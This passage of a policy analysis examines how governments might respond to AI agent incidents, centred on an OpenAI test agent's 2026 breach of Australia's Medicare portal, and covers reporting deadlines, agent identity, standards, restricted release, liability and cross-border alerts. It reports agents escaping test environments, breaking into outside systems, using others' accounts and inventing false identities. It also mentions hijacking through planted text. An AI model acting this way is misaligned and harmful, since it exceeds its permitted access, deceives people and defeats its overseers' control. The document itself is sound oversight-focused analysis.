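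Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
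| 11 September | Staff notice the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He described the attack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

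The criticism of OpenAI is fair, but the delay had several causes. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which it did by reviewing billions of past runs. It then waited at least 29 days before writing to Australia. The email went unread for a day and a half, and senior officials did not hear about it for nine days.

#### What each rule would have changed

| Rule | Who reports | Effect on the Medicare case | Main gap |
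|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour notice under the proposed incident regime | The developer, to a government agency | Notice by 13 August | May not cover a model that the developer has not released |
| The ten US practices | The developer, by choice | Could have shortened every stage | Nobody has to follow them |
| EU AI Act | The developer, to European authorities | Perhaps none | Covers only serious incidents, and the victim was in Australia |
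| Paris Call | Signers share "timely information" | Perhaps an earlier warning | No deadline, and Australia is not among the listed signers |
| US critical infrastructure rules | The victim, to the US government | None | The victim did not know |

If the 24-hour rule had applied, it would have brought the notice forward by 28 days, about a third of the 83 days that passed before OpenAI's email. But it may not have covered this agent, which was internal, because the proposal ties incidents to claims that a developer makes before releasing a system to the public. A similar law would need to cover models in training and testing, where this attack and the one on Hugging Face both began.

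The rule would also need to specify who must be notified. A notice to an agency in Washington would not have fixed a flaw in a portal in Canberra unless somebody passed it on. The developer should therefore notify both its own government and the owner of the affected system. If OpenAI had reached Services Australia on 13 August, and staff had again needed four days to confirm the flaw, they would have confirmed it by 17 August instead of 15 September. Earlier notice couldn't have undone the theft, but it would have given other attackers four weeks less to find the same flaw.

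American rules for critical infrastructure put the reporting duty on the victim instead. Under a 2022 law, operators of services such as power and water will have to report serious attacks on themselves, although Poireault (2026), in *US*, found in September that key details remained uncertain. Such a duty works when the victim notices the attack first, but Services Australia learned about the attack on it from the attacker's owner.

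None of the reporting deadlines would have shortened the first 54 days, because each starts only when somebody discovers the incident. A strict deadline could make matters worse by penalising a company that searches its old records and finds an incident. Lawmakers could address both problems by requiring developers to monitor their agents and review past runs at set intervals, and by treating late discovery more leniently than late reporting. The US practices recommend monitoring for unexpected activity, the measure most likely to have caught the agent in June.

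Governments also need to improve how they handle the reports they receive. OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A standard form reporting that an AI agent had already entered the system, sent to a contact on duty at all hours, could have saved most of the nine days. This supports CNAS's case for building up the government's ability to respond, since a faster report achieves little if nobody acts on it.

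The volume of reports could also be a problem. If one run in a million produced a near-miss, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports. The US agencies recommend that organisations set severity scores in advance, so that a failed attempt to open a web page doesn't get the same treatment as a break-in. A sensible rule would require prompt notice when an agent has reached somebody else's system and a periodic summary of all other incidents.

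### Identification of agents

Hugging Face couldn't tell from its own records whose agents had broken in. If the traffic had carried a verifiable label naming OpenAI, Hugging Face might have needed only to telephone the company. The joint guidance already recommends a cryptographic identity for each agent inside an organisation. The policy question is whether agents should also have to carry an identity that outsiders can verify.

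NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which covers identity, security and how different agents work together (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). In October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. These are early steps towards a standard, and websites can't yet rely on one.

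Criminals will not label their agents honestly, so identification does little to stop those agents directly. It can help indirectly, because if most legitimate agents identify themselves, a website can restrict agents that don't, much as the pump company can accept quotations from unknown suppliers only through a form. Some harmless users would also lose access, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

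Identification doesn't reveal that an agent has been hijacked, because its credentials are still genuine, and a self-directed agent may avoid its label. Mythos 5 invented several false identities, and OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts. The label would be more reliable if the developer's network attached it to all outgoing traffic and the agent couldn't remove it. The US practices already recommend sending any network access through a monitored gateway. An agent that escaped the gateway would lose the label too, so identification would be more useful for tracing agents allowed online than those that had broken out.

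### Technical standards

Standards matter most against agent hijacking, because it exploits weaknesses in how agents read messages and pass on permissions. Schroeder de Witt calls for protocols that let agents work together while preventing insecure behaviour, but notes that much of agents' usefulness comes from free-form language. Schroeder de Witt treats measuring this trade-off between security and performance as a research problem, which is a reason not to write one rigid format into law yet.

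NIST is still settling the vocabulary for attacks on agents. On 9 November it published a draft classification of these attacks and the defences against them, which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Without a shared vocabulary, two companies can report the same attack under different names. More than 400 people attended an earlier NIST workshop on AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

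The October practices are more concrete. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the federal government's most detailed advice on securing the environments where developers test models. Several read like a response to OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from exchanging messages. The agencies advise developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels, use infrastructure only once where possible, and verify containment before letting agents resume.

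R Street argues that such guidelines should stay voluntary and be tailored to each sector. A hospital and a pump maker face different dangers, so a single rule for both may not fit either. R Street also says agents can help overstretched security teams, citing a worldwide shortage of more than four million cybersecurity workers. Heavy rules on agents could therefore weaken defenders as well as attackers.

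This argument works well for companies that use agents but less well for developers, whose experiments can harm people in any sector. The Medicare agent belonged to a technology company and broke into a health agency's portal, so health care guidelines would not have applied to the people who ran it. Voluntary rules also depend on a company's own interest in following them, which is weak when outsiders bear the loss.

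Contracts can still make voluntary standards binding. The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's initiative to influence what buyers require of their suppliers, and possibly what regulators expect of the industries they supervise. The pump company could refuse to buy an agent that didn't meet the standard. Using contracts is quicker than passing legislation, but it affects only companies that want to sell something, and it has little effect on a model that a developer keeps to itself.

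### Restricted access

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations, to keep a model with exceptional hacking ability away from people who would use it in operated agents. No law required this restriction. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

The benefit is a head start for defenders, which can last only until downloadable models catch up and helps only companies that install repairs. If catching up takes six months and the pump company needs 30 days to install each repair, the company can use about five of those months.

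Critics can fairly object that a private company decides who receives protection first. Large software makers were natural candidates because fixing their products protects millions of users, but no large firm will check the pump company's custom ordering software. A government could reduce this problem by publishing criteria for access to the model and reserving places for organisations such as hospitals and water companies, though each added organisation raises the risk that somebody leaks or misuses the model.

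Restricted release does not protect against self-directed agents in the developer's own laboratory. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Keeping a model from the public can create false confidence if the company tests it with the safeguards off and a route to the internet. The Paris Call is useful here because it includes a promise by developers to have ways of shutting models down "during training and internal use" as well as after release.

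Nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The signers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's safeguards, but they also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety. They don't explain how to reduce the danger while keeping those benefits.

### Liability

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%. If a break-in would cost other people $30 million, the safeguard prevents an average of $2.4 million in harm each year, which is more than it costs. But a developer that never pays for other people's losses saves $1 million a year by going without it. Liability is meant to make the developer pay for those losses, so that it has a financial reason to adopt the safeguard.

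Hammond and colleagues want researchers to work out who should answer for harm that no single AI system caused. The governments that signed the Paris Call recognise a need to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Both leave open how to assign that responsibility. If a doctored quotation misleads the pump company's agent, a court might have to divide the loss among the fraudster, the company that granted the permissions and the developer whose model followed the planted text. Blame is simpler to assign in a self-directed attack because no outside attacker shares it.

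California has begun to test the question under existing law. In mid-November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards.

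No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it missed early signals, so some of the facts are not in much doubt. That does not settle whether those failures broke the law, and old laws on nuisance and business practices may fit agents badly. But a state can use existing laws at once, while a new statute could take years.

The complaint also bears on reporting. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the office says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) sums up the charge as stonewalling. If the charge is accurate, voluntarily publishing selected cases is a poor substitute for a duty to answer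 an investigator's questions.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make companies more secretive, because every report may become evidence against them. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by barring the use of promptly filed reports to prove fault, while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. They could also penalize concealment more heavily than the incident itself. In the Paris Call, governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would let employees report incidents that management wanted to keep quiet.

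### International alerts

The Medicare agent crossed a border easily, but the warning about it took nearly three months to follow. At the Paris talks, French president Emmanuel Macron set out three priorities: faster sharing of serious alerts, independent public assessments, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Alerts could help with all three kinds of hostile agent, because one country could warn others about a criminal's automated system, a weakness in widely used agent software, or a model that had broken out of a test.

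The declaration calls rapid alert systems essential and says they should build on existing arrangements for cyber security. That keeps the cost down, because national cyber agencies already exchange warnings about conventional attacks. But the signers only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber and control incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline and do not define which incidents qualify.

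The declaration is also limited by who has signed it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a Turkish news report based on a Canadian government statement, lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signers, which probably explains the extra countries. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither includes the United States, China, Australia, Google or Meta.

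Governments may also hesitate to share what they know, because an alert with enough detail to repair a flaw can also help an attacker who intercepts it. Leaving out the detail may make the alert useless. Cyber agencies handle this by warning the owners of affected systems privately before telling the public. The same approach would suit incidents involving AI agents, but each country would need to name an office that can receive warnings at any hour and find the right owner. Any two governments could arrange this between themselves without waiting for a wider agreement.
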